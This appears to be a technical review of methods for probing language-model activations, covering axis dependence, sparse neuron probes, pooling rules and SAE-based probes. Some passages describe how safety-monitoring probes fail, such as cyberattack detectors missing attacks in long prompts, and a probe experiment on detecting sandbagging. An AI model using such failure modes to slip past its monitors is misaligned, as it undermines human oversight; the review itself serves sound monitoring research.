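| Linear probe with an L1 penalty | No | No |
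| Per-coordinate standardization, then L2 probe | No | Yes |
| Difference of means | Yes | No |
| Full whitening then L2 probe, or LDA | Yes | Yes |
| LDA with a constant added to each variance | Yes | No |
| Cosine similarity | Yes | No |
| Top k neurons by difference in means | No | No |
| Top k neurons by correlation, then probe without a penalty | No | Yes |
| Decision tree with single-coordinate splits | No | Yes |
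| Linear probe trained with Adam and stopped early | No | No |

### When a few coordinates dominate cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Rotating the axes doesn't change it, but a coordinate with very large values can dominate it. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that this was a serious problem in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They split the cosine similarity of random pairs of tokens into the contribution of each coordinate. In two late layers of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. They call such coordinates "rogue dimensions".

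In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged close to zero. Two vectors with 180 in that coordinate and unrelated values of about ±0.77 in the other 767 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

A coordinate that is always 180 would raise all similarities without changing which pairs are most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the dominant coordinates and checked how well the new similarities matched the old ones. In XLNet's final layer, similarities computed without one coordinate explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones. In GPT-2's final layer, the figure was 82% without one coordinate and 23% without three. For word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, it stayed close to 100%.

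The dominant coordinates mostly responded to full stops and to the first position in the text. Setting them to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions. Cosine similarity can thus depend almost entirely on coordinates that the model barely uses in those layers.

Timkey and van Schijndel tried four corrections and compared the resulting similarities with human ratings of word pairs. Standardizing each coordinate worked best and helped in all but the early layers of BERT. Replacing values with their ranks helped in every layer, but often by less. Subtracting the mean vector helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also varied a lot. Removing the top seven principal components generally helped, but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2.

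The two corrections that failed in GPT-2's final layer are rotationally invariant, while standardization and ranking depend on the axes. This suggests that the native axes help correct the problem, probably because the dominant directions lie close to them. If we rotated the activations first, the same directions would still dominate the similarities, but standardization could no longer shrink them separately. Full whitening could do this in any axes, but it wasn't among the four corrections. The problem doesn't seem limited to older models, since Delisle and Tan found in 2026 that one direction held at least 70% of the variance in the layers they studied.

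### What sparse probes found

In the most systematic early study of probes on a few neurons, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes that could use at most k MLP neurons. They tested more than 100 features, such as the language of a text or a person's occupation, in seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The table shows average F1 scores in the best layer for each feature. F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

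| How the neurons were chosen | 1 neuron | 8 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 |
| Largest difference in class means | 0.832 | 0.890 |
| Largest weights in an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.906 |
| Search for the best combination | 0.831 | 0.902 |

The simplest method did nearly as well as a search that took about 180 times as long, although the search often hit its one-minute time limit. Eight random neurons also scored surprisingly high, so a good score from a handful of neurons is weak evidence that those neurons are special.

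Some individual neurons were good detectors of context. In the smallest model, switching off one neuron that responded to French raised the model's loss on French text by 8% and barely changed its loss on other languages. In the largest model, switching off one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Detecting other features took several neurons. Three polysemantic neurons each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked.

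Sparse probes worked badly for some features. A probe needed about 1,024 neurons to tell true statements from false ones with 90% accuracy, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe detected unexpected endings rather than falsehood.

They also compared neurons with random directions. For two-word phrases in the early layers of Pythia-1B, they multiplied the activations by a random Gaussian matrix and looked for the best single coordinates again. The original neurons gave better F1 scores. A Gaussian matrix changes lengths and angles, so it isn't a rotation, but this matters little for single-coordinate probes, since each new coordinate is a random direction either way. Unequal variances are a bigger concern, since they could produce a gap even if no neuron had a meaning of its own.

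Another of their baselines is less informative because it compares the best k neurons out of thousands with k directions chosen at random. Selecting the best neurons would give them an advantage even if their axes were arbitrary. A fair comparison would rotate the full set of axes and select the best k from it in the same way.

### Rankings of neurons

Researchers often use a probe to rank neurons by importance, then judge the ranking by how well the same probe does with only the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this method doesn't separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe. They studied grammatical properties such as tense and gender in nine languages, using as neurons the 768 coordinates of a multilingual BERT model's hidden states, not its MLP neurons.

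Antverg and Belinkov combined two kinds of probe with three rankings of the coordinates. One probe was a linear classifier, and the other modeled the activations of each class as a Gaussian distribution. Each probe produced one ranking, and the third sorted coordinates by the difference between class averages. They also tested each ranking in reverse order and added a random one.

In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, either the linear or the Gaussian probe did better with a random or reversed ranking of neurons than the other did with the neurons it ranked highest. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better because it had memorized which words went with which labels, and sometimes it failed because the activations weren't Gaussian. With few neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own. A high score for the 50 top-ranked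 neurons therefore doesn't show that they are the best 50.

A ranking can also identify neurons that contain information the model doesn't use. To test this, Antverg and Belinkov shifted each top-ranked neuron toward its average for the other class, with larger shifts for higher-ranked neurons. They then checked whether the model predicted the same word with a different grammatical property, such as "made" instead of "makes". For Spanish gender in an early layer, shifting 50 neurons changed the word in the intended way in 37% of cases. Setting 50 neurons to zero almost never changed the prediction.

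Ranking neurons by the difference between class averages usually gave the best results in this test, although it did worse than the other rankings for probing. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it tends to find the neurons that the model uses. But the test favors this ranking, because each coordinate is shifted in proportion to the difference between its class averages, and the ranking puts the coordinates with the largest differences first. It therefore changes the activation vector more than the other rankings do for the same number of coordinates. A fairer test would make the total change equally large for every ranking.

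None of these comparisons shows whether the native axes are special, because a random ranking reorders those axes without replacing them with other directions. For the same reason, the overlap between Spanish and French is only weak evidence that the native axes are special. The two languages shared 70 of their top 100 coordinates for grammatical number, compared with 13 expected by chance, but if the difference between singular and plural points in a similar direction in both languages, its largest entries will mostly coincide in any set of axes.

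### Should a probe ignore the axes?

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that if two models give the same output scores for every input, then under mild conditions an invertible linear map, possibly with a shift, turns one model's final hidden vectors into the other's. They argue that if a probe can detect a property in one model, a probe of the same kind should be able to detect it in the other. Otherwise, the result reflects the coordinates and not what the models represent.

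Some families of simple probes remain the same family under all such maps. If one of these families consists of weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of functions, it must be the set of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes with an offset are the degree 1 case. Degree 2 adds squares and products of coordinates, which can detect combinations that no linear probe can.

A quadratic probe with few terms generally needs more terms when the axes are rotated. In the French and sport example, the product xy is positive only for French texts about sport. In the rotated coordinates u and v, the same function is (v² − u²)/2, which has two terms instead of one. In thousands of dimensions, one term can become millions. Lee and Kondor therefore limit the number of products of linear scores, (a·x)(c·x), instead of the number of terms, because such a product stays a single product after any linear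 map. On a task that compares two tokens, adding one product to a linear probe raised its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, by 17 to 20 percentage points.

Their theorem describes which functions a family contains, so it doesn't determine which one training selects. Linear probes form a stable family, but training with an L1 penalty or Adam can still select a different member after a rotation. The symmetry they start from applies to the final layer. In an MLP's hidden layer, we can only reorder neurons and sometimes rescale them, so the same reasoning would allow a probe there to depend on the axes, but not on an arbitrary scale. An argument from what models could compute also doesn't establish what training favors. No rotationally invariant probe could detect the small advantage of native axes that de Varda and colleagues measured.

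Leask and Al Moubayed write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of example activation vectors instead of a list of coordinates. As few as ten vectors are enough, with no loss of performance on the task. If the activations are rotated, the weighted sum rotates with them, so the same weights still give the right direction. They report that their probes are also invariant to affine transformations (any invertible linear map with a shift). This helps explain why a probe trained on a base model can fail after fine-tuning. In some cases, part of the failure came from a simple transformation of the space, and the structure of the representation had changed less than other methods suggested.

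### A test for any probing result

Anyone who claims that particular neurons encode a property can check whether the native axes matter:

1. Run the whole probing procedure on the native activations, including standardization, selection of neurons and tuning of the penalty.
2. Draw a random rotation and apply it to both the training and the test activations.
3. Repeat the whole procedure from the beginning on the rotated activations, with the same split of the data.
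4. Do this for many rotations and compare the native score with the range of rotated scores.

We need to choose the neurons again and refit the probe after each rotation. If we rotated only the test data, every probe would fail. If we kept the neuron positions chosen in the native axes, we would be comparing carefully selected dimensions with arbitrary ones. We also need more than one rotation, because some rotations put a useful direction near an axis by luck. With 19 rotations, the native score would beat all the rotated scores only 1 time in 20 if the native axes were no different from random ones.

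| Outcome | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The predictions are identical for every rotation | The method is rotationally invariant, so its result is no evidence about the axes |
| The predictions differ, but the native score is within the range of rotated scores | The native axes have no detectable advantage for this property |
| The native score is clearly higher | The property lies closer to the native axes than to random ones, or the coordinates have very unequal variances |
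| The native score is clearly lower | Most native coordinates may share a signal that hides the property |

The test also catches mistakes. An L2 probe should make the same predictions before and after rotation, apart from rounding error. If it doesn't, something else in the procedure, such as standardization or early stopping, depends on the axes.

To rule out unequal variances as the cause of a gap, we can first whiten the activations while staying as close as possible to the native axes. Whitening works well only with more examples than coordinates, so for small data sets it may be better to estimate the covariances from a large amount of unlabeled text.

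The size of the gap depends on k, the number of coordinates the probe uses. Suppose 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates have equal variance and a feature lies exactly on one native axis. That coordinate has a correlation of 1 with the feature. After a random rotation, the best single coordinate reaches only about 0.06, and the best 100 together reach about 0.41. All 4,096 together still reach 1, because rotation removes no information. An advantage of the native axes should therefore be easiest to see at small k. De Varda and colleagues found that linear probes have more concentrated weights in the native axes, which is a reason to expect an advantage at small k but doesn't show how much accuracy a sparse probe would gain.

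The rotation test can also help to interpret a property that needs several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of athletes, so a probe for athletes in general may need one neuron per sport. With a single neuron, that probe would score low, as would a probe for a feature in a random direction. With several neurons, rotation would lower the athlete probe's score a lot, while the other probe would score about the same before and after rotation.

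## What happens to the axes when activations are pooled over tokens?

A language model produces one activation vector per token, but a probe often has to produce one output for a whole text. Pooling combines the vectors, or the probe's scores for them, into one. Some pooling rules act on each coordinate separately, which can make the result depend on the axes even if the probe itself doesn't.

### The rules and their formulas

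Let a₁, …, aₙ be the activation vectors of a text with n tokens, and let sₜ = w·aₜ be the score a linear probe with weights w gives token t. Most of the definitions below come from two papers. *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov et al., 2025) defines the pooling rules that return a vector, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) defines those that return a score.

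| Rule | Formula | Same after rotation? |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | aₙ | Yes |
| Mean | (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n | Yes |
| Elementwise maximum | Coordinate i is the largest of a₁ᵢ, …, aₙᵢ | No |
| Maximum of scores | max(s₁, …, sₙ) | Yes |
| Maximum of rolling means | Largest average of T neighboring scores | Yes |
| Softmax-weighted scores | Σₜ pₜsₜ, where pₜ = exp(sₜ/φ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ/φ) | Yes |
| Attention | Σₜ pₜ(v·aₜ), where pₜ = exp(q·aₜ) / Σᵤ exp(q·aᵤ) | Yes |

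The softmax rule gives the mean of the scores when the temperature φ is very high and their maximum when it is very low. An attention probe learns one direction, q, that determines how much each token counts, and another, v, that scores the token. EleutherAI's *attention probes* also learn weights for a token's position in the text.

The mean commutes with rotation because

(Qa₁ + … + Qaₙ)/n = Q(a₁ + … + aₙ)/n.

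The same holds for any weighted average if the weights don't depend on the axes. For example, one of the 19 rules in *PoolBench* (2026) averages only over nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Rules that pool scores don't depend on the axes either, because rotating w along with the activations leaves every score unchanged. Training can still make a probe depend on the axes. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes using AdamW with early stopping, a combination that isn't rotationally invariant.

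Unlike the mean, the elementwise maximum depends on which axes we use. Suppose a text has two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and we get the same result if we rotate the tokens, average them and rotate back. Their elementwise maximum is (1, 1) in the native axes. If we first rotate by 45 degrees, as in the French and sport example, the tokens become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their maximum is then (0.71, 0.71), which rotates back to (1, 0). Starting with a 45-degree rotation in the other direction gives (0, 1) after rotating back.

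The elementwise maximum of two vectors a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b), so it allows only the same changes of basis as ReLU, which are reordering the coordinates and rescaling them by positive factors. Flipping a coordinate's sign turns its maximum into its minimum.

"Softmax pooling" can refer to a rule that depends on the axes, as it does when the softmax is applied to each coordinate separately, or to one that doesn't. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, describe a weighted sum whose weights come from a softmax over the activations themselves, which seems to give each coordinate its own weights. For the two tokens above, such a rule gives (0.73, 0.73) in the native axes but (0.80, 0.20) if we rotate the activations before pooling and rotate the result back.

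### Pooling before or after scoring

For a linear probe, it makes no difference whether we average the vectors and score the result or score every token and average the scores:

w·(a₁ + … + aₙ)/n + b = ((w·a₁ + b) + … + (w·aₙ + b))/n.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the probe to each token and then averages the scores, which also shows how much each token contributed. This matches applying the probe to the averaged activations only if the probe's weights are the same in both cases. A probe trained on single tokens will usually have different weights from one trained on averages.

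Averaging activations before applying the probe and averaging the probe's outputs afterward also give different results if we average probabilities instead of scores. Two tokens with scores of 10 and −2 have an average score of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98. Their separate probabilities are almost 1 and 0.12, which average to 0.56. The order also matters for a probe with a hidden layer, because the average of ReLU(1) and ReLU(−1) is 0.5, while the ReLU of the average of 1 and −1 is 0.

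With max pooling, even a linear probe can give different results depending on whether it is applied before or after pooling. For example, the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the elementwise maximum (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1) gives each token a score of 1, so the maximum score is 1, but it gives the pooled vector a score of 2. With weights (1, −1), the tokens score 1 and −1, so the maximum score is again 1, but the pooled vector scores 0.

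Suppose the first coordinate marks French words and the second marks words about sport. If a text contains a French word for soup, (1, 0), and an English word for football, (0, 1), their elementwise maximum is (1, 1), which doesn't belong to either token. A text with one French word for football has the same maximum. The maximum therefore shows whether both properties occur somewhere in the text, but not whether they occur together in one word.

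The mean, (0.5, 0.5), also matches neither token, but a linear probe's score for it equals the average of the probe's scores for the two tokens. Scoring each token separately and taking the maximum score avoids both problems, because that score always comes from one real token and doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

### Why the elementwise maximum suits latents and neurons

An SAE latent or a ReLU neuron is zero when it is inactive and positive when it is active, so its maximum over a text is its strongest response at any token. The choice of axes isn't arbitrary here. A ReLU neuron can be rescaled, but this only rescales its maximum. The sign of a SwiGLU neuron is a convention, so we would need to keep its minimum as well.

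For ReLU units, we can also take the maximum before or after the nonlinearity. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the token with the largest input also has the largest output:

max(ReLU(h₁), …, ReLU(hₙ)) = ReLU(max(h₁, …, hₙ)).

This doesn't quite hold for SiLU, which dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. For inputs of −1 and −5, the maximum of the outputs is −0.03, but SiLU applied to the maximum input gives −0.27. In a SwiGLU layer the error can be much larger, because the largest values of the two branches can come from different tokens. With a TopK SAE, pooling before the TopK step would leave at most k active latents for the whole text, while pooling after it can leave many more.

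In all these cases, h must be the unit's own input. Applying the encoder to the elementwise maximum of the residual stream gives a different result, because the encoder mixes coordinates.

Residual-stream coordinates are poorly suited to this rule. Suppose a 4,096-dimensional stream has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, and one token out of 1,000 has a feature with strength 10 in a random direction. A probe along that direction gives the token a score of about 10, while the largest score from noise is about 3.2, so taking the maximum score over tokens detects the feature easily. But the feature changes a typical coordinate by only about 0.16, while the largest noise value in each coordinate is about 3.2.

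The elementwise maximum does no better than the mean here. Any given token has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the largest value in a given coordinate, so a small change at one token moves the maximum by about a thousandth of that change on average, the same as for the mean. The maximum is also about 11 times as noisy from text to text. If the feature lay exactly on an axis, that coordinate's maximum would be about 10, so the advantage of using the maximum depends on features lying close to the axes.

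### What happens in long texts

The table uses the same numbers to show how text length affects the mean and maximum of scores. It assumes that one token has a signal of 10 and that every score includes noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Tokens | Signal in the mean | Signal relative to the noise in the mean | Typical largest noise value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
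| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 4.9 |

Averaging over n tokens divides a signal at a single token by n but reduces independent noise only by a factor of √n, so the signal becomes harder to detect as n grows. A signal present at every token is easier to detect by averaging than by taking the maximum. If each of 1,000 tokens has a signal of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean signal is still 0.5, about 16 times the remaining noise. The maximum would rise only from about 3.2 to 3.7, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

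The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer text gives noise more chances to produce a high score. With a threshold of 4, noise alone would trigger an alarm in about 3% of texts with 1,000 tokens and 96% of texts with 100,000. Real activations often have heavier tails than a Gaussian, which makes false alarms more frequent. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the same trade-off between diluting signals and being sensitive to outliers.

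Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found both failures in practice. They used only short prompts to train probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and to choose the probes' thresholds. They then tested the probes on prompts that were mostly code and up to about a million tokens long.

| Probe | Harmless prompts flagged, short | Harmless prompts flagged, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long |
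|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of rolling attention averages | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

MultiMax takes the maximum score over tokens for each of several learned directions, or heads, and adds these maxima. In a long text, every head is likely to give some token a high score by chance, so the errors accumulate. The fixed threshold is part of the problem, since one that rose with text length would cause fewer false alarms.

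In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks, which contradicts their statement that attention probes trigger too often on long texts. The pattern looks like dilution. Suppose q·a is 7 for the one relevant token and 0 for all others. That token gets 52% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 0.1% in a text of a million. To keep half of the weight, its q·a would have to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. The values for irrelevant tokens also vary, so some will be high by chance. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) makes this point about attention inside language models, where a relevant token competes with the highest-scoring of many distractors.

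Softmax-weighted scores have the same weakness. If one of 1,000 tokens has a score of 10 and the others have 0, the pooled score is 9.6 at a temperature of φ = 1 but only 0.07 at φ = 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues used. The plain mean would be 0.01. Training can partly compensate for a high temperature by making the probe's weights larger.

Rolling means are a compromise between averaging the whole text and taking the highest single-token score. Kramár and colleagues used ten-token windows, with attention weights inside each window. With a plain average, a ten-token phrase with a signal of 3 at every token gives a window average of about 3, while ten-token averages of noise reach only about 1.5, even in a text of a million tokens. The highest single-token score in the phrase would be about 4.5, which is below the 4.9 that noise alone reaches in a text that long. The window's length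 matters, since a signal of 10 at just one token would shrink to 1.

Last-token pooling doesn't directly dilute a signal by averaging it over tokens, and the last token can attend to everything before it. But the model is trained to predict what comes next, so the last token's activation may lack properties of the text that don't help with that prediction. The activation can also depend on how the text ends.

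### What the rules can and cannot express

Very different sets of tokens can have the same mean. For example, the tokens (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same mean as (2, 0) and (0, 0), although the first pair varies along the second axis and the other pair along the first. The elementwise maximum separates the two pairs in the native axes, giving (1, 1) and (2, 0). After the 45-degree rotation, it is (1.41, 1.41) for both pairs.

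Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often this happens in models that turn texts into vectors. Their score for a pair of texts is

(1 − distance between means) × (distance between covariances),

with both distances scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The pairs in the example would score 0.5. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, BERT averaged 0.396, but GTE-base, a version of BERT fine-tuned to give related texts similar vectors, averaged only 0.018. The fine-tuned models mostly avoid the problem because the token vectors within each text lie close together. One of them, though, had a higher score than the model it came from. Probes usually read models without this kind of fine-tuning, so the low scores may not apply to them.

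A weighted average of token vectors doesn't preserve how many there were. If we duplicate every token vector in a text, the mean stays the same, and so does the output of an attention probe without position weights. *What Softmax Throws Away* (2026) calls this repetition invariance. The maximum doesn't change either, even if we duplicate only some of the tokens. Duplicating every token doubles the sum, so a sum can represent how much evidence a text contains, but it also grows with length when there is no evidence.

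#### How sensitive each rule is

Ennadir and colleagues derived limits on how much a small transformer's output can change when its input changes slightly. The limits for different pooling rules differ only by a factor, which is 1/√n for the mean, 1 for the last token, √n for the sum and √min(n, d) for the elementwise maximum. They conclude that the mean suits tasks that depend on the whole text, while rules with larger factors suit tasks that depend on local details.

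The mean's small factor shows that it smooths out small changes. The larger factors are only upper limits, so they don't prove that the other rules preserve more information. The factor for the maximum also depends on how we measure the change in the input. A coordinate's maximum can't move by more than the largest change in that coordinate at any token, so if we measure the total change by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the factor is 1, the same as for the last token.

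#### Functions of sets

Another body of theory treats the tokens as an unordered set. A Deep Sets model applies a learned function to each element, adds the results and applies a second function to the sum. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) proves that such a model can represent every continuous function of up to M numbers only if the sum has at least M dimensions. The maximum is a function that requires this many, though a max-pooling model can represent it with a single dimension, as *Equilibrium Aggregation* (2022) notes.

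This limit applies to exact representation. For a good approximation of the maximum, one dimension is enough:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/k) · ln(exp(kx₁) + … + exp(kxₙ)).

The error is at most ln(n)/k, which is about 0.07 for n = 1,000 tokens and k = 100. This may still be hard to learn, because a large k makes the numbers inside the sum very large.

*On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024) reports a theorem by Bueno and Hylton that, if texts can have any length, only constant functions can be approximated uniformly, meaning equally well at every length, by both a mean-based and a max-based model. A simple case shows why. If a very long text consists only of the word A, adding one B hardly changes a mean-based function. Adding more Bs until the As are a tiny minority doesn't change a max-based function, because both words were already present. Removing the As then hardly changes a mean-based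 function. A function that both models can approximate must therefore have the same value for a text of As as for a text of Bs.

So the mean is suited to measuring what share of a text is French, and the maximum to detecting whether any of it is. These results assume that only pooling combines tokens. But a transformer's attention layers have already combined information across tokens before pooling, so even the last token's activations may contain a count or a comparison.

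### Which tokens should a mean include?

The first token can dominate the mean because of its massive activations. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the middle layers of several models, the first token's vector was hundreds to thousands of times as long as the others. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, and the first vector has length 1,000 while the rest have length 1. The first token contributes a vector of length 5 to the mean. The other 199 together contribute a vector of length at most about 1, and only about 0.07 if they point in random directions.

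If every text starts with the same special token, that token's contribution to the mean carries no information about the content, since the first token can't attend to anything after it. But it can make different texts look similar. Two means that share a component of norm 5 and have unrelated remainders of norm 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.96. The shared component also shrinks as texts get longer, from a norm of 10 for 100 tokens to 5 for 200. If spam emails in a data set are longer than other emails, a probe could seem to detect spam while mostly measuring length.

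The same token distorts principal components. Let M be the squared length of the first vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. A theorem by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues implies that a single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. In the example, this lower bound is 99.98%.

De Varda and colleagues left the first token out of the average when they compared axes, which removes this problem. But the token should still be included in the model's input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the special starting token made massive activations disappear in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models, but made all the Gemma models tested worse at predicting text.

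Excluding one token isn't always enough, because full stops and line breaks can have massive activations too. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding a special starting token in Mixtral-8x7B moved only some of the massive activations to that token. Dividing every vector by its length before averaging is a more general remedy, and it works whichever axes are used. It limits each token's contribution to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens, but discards any information in the lengths.

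The problem is much smaller in some models and layers. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector is only about ten times as long as the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found ratios below ten in the last layers of their models. But they also found that linear probes worked best at 25–75% of a model's depth, where the first token's vector is often longest.

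Max-pooling can also fail when a coordinate has a large positive value at the first token of every text, because that value becomes the maximum and hides the coordinate's values at all other tokens. SAE latents can cause a similar problem if they respond to whichever token comes first. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) put "1." in front of sentences such as "I saw the cute cat", and several latents that had responded to "I" then responded to the "1". If we include the first token, max-pooling will mark such latents as active in every text.

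Even when the first token is excluded, the choice of which tokens to average can change a result. In a 2026 experiment, the experimenter trained two probes on role-playing dialogues and tested whether they could detect sandbagging, or deliberately poor answers, in 912 responses. One probe used activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged over the whole response, and the other used activations averaged over its last four tokens. The experimenter then replaced each response with a fixed sentence that gave the same answer. The table shows the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

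| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same change of wording raised one score by 0.207 and lowered the other by 0.192. None of these probes worked well, and the fixed sentence removed the reasoning that the original labels were based on, so the experiment is weak evidence about detecting deception. But both pooling rules are means, which commute with rotation, so a different choice of axes at the pooling step couldn't have caused the reversal.

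## Which inputs and pooling rules make the most accurate probes?

Several comparisons of probes changed the input (raw activations or SAE latents) and the pooling rule at once, which explains much of the disagreement about whether SAEs improve probes.

### Raw activations or SAE latents?

In October 2024, Bricken and other Anthropic researchers reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that probes on SAE latents did slightly better than probes on raw activations. They used a single dataset and fine-tuned the SAE partly on data related to the task. To pool over the tokens of a text, they took the maximum of each latent and, for the baseline, of each raw coordinate. Using the same rule for both puts the raw activations at a disadvantage, because an elementwise maximum is a sensible summary only if individual coordinates mean something.

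In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another, and trained probes on the last token's activations in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For the SAE probes, they kept up to 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. For the raw activations, they had five methods available: logistic regression with an L2 penalty, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, an ensemble of decision trees and a small neural network.

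One test of sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes imitated someone who has to choose a probe without seeing the test data. For each task, it recorded the test score of the method with the best validation score, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. With about 1,000 training examples per task, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The main results also held for Llama 3.1 8B.

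SAE probes didn't improve average results when training data were scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled. Kantamneni and colleagues tested these conditions because a dictionary of likely concepts could help more when the data are poor, by narrowing the search. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and they flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes also tended to do worse on eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, because it doesn't respond to the French phrase at all.

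SAE probes improved when more latents were active per token and when the probe could use more of them, while dictionary size mattered little. This suggests that SAE probes lose accuracy partly because the SAE discards information. Newer SAE designs brought no statistically significant improvement.

All these probes saw only the last token. On 60 randomly chosen tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also tried pooling:

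| SAE probe | Raw-activation probe | Tasks on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum of each latent over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two, by validation score | Last token or attention probe, by validation score | 8.7% |

Max-pooling made the SAE probes look much better, but more than half of that gain disappeared once attention probes let the raw activations pool too. The reported win rates don't match whole numbers of tasks out of 60, but all three fit 46 tasks, with 1 SAE win before pooling, 9 with max-pooling, and 4 after the attention probes were added. If 46 is the right count, the attention probes changed the outcome on only five tasks. The result is a good reason to distrust comparisons in which only one side can pool, but it's weak evidence about how large the remaining difference is.

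### Directions, sparsity or pooling?

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found SAEs more useful. They trained an SAE with 512,000 latents on GPT-4o and tested probes for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on max-pooled latents generally beat probes on raw last-token activations on the first three tasks. On sentiment, they did worse when training data were scarce, apparently because most of the signal was in the last token. Tillman and Mossing didn't include attention probes, so their raw baseline again used only one token.

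They also tested probes on an SAE's pre-activations, the values it computes before setting most of them to zero. With max-pooling, these probes did about as well as probes on latents, so the step that makes the latents sparse isn't what helps the probe.

The algebra makes this less surprising. Let eᵢ be the encoder's direction for latent i and cᵢ its offset. For one token with activation vector a, a linear probe on the pre-activations computes

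Σᵢ vᵢ(eᵢ·a + cᵢ) = (Σᵢ vᵢeᵢ)·a + Σᵢ vᵢcᵢ,

which is just a linear probe on a. Pre-activations at a single token can therefore change which linear probe training prefers, but they can't express anything new. If we first take the maximum over tokens, the score becomes

Σᵢ vᵢ maxₜ(eᵢ·aₜ + cᵢ),

which no single direction can reproduce. Each term can respond to a different token. This is almost the MultiMax probe from Google DeepMind's work on Gemini, which also adds up the maxima of several scores. The main difference is that the labels determine the directions in MultiMax, while the SAE learns its directions without labels.

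Sparsifying changes little when taking each latent's maximum over the text, because Tillman and Mossing set every value below a fixed threshold to zero when probing. The result is then either the latent's maximum pre-activation or zero. Sparsifying discards far more at a single token, where only about 64 of the 512,000 latents are active. On sentiment, where the last token was best, probes on pre-activations were competitive with probes on raw activations.

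Pooling alone isn't enough either, because taking the maximum of each raw coordinate made probes worse than using the last token. The learned directions are therefore the most likely explanation. Sparsity may still matter indirectly, because the SAE learned these directions by reconstructing each vector from a few latents. But the SAE also has far more directions than there are native axes, and Tillman and Mossing selected the 1,000 most useful ones. A fair control would draw 512,000 random directions, select 1,000 by the same rule and take their maxima. This seems worth doing because some of Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs performed well.

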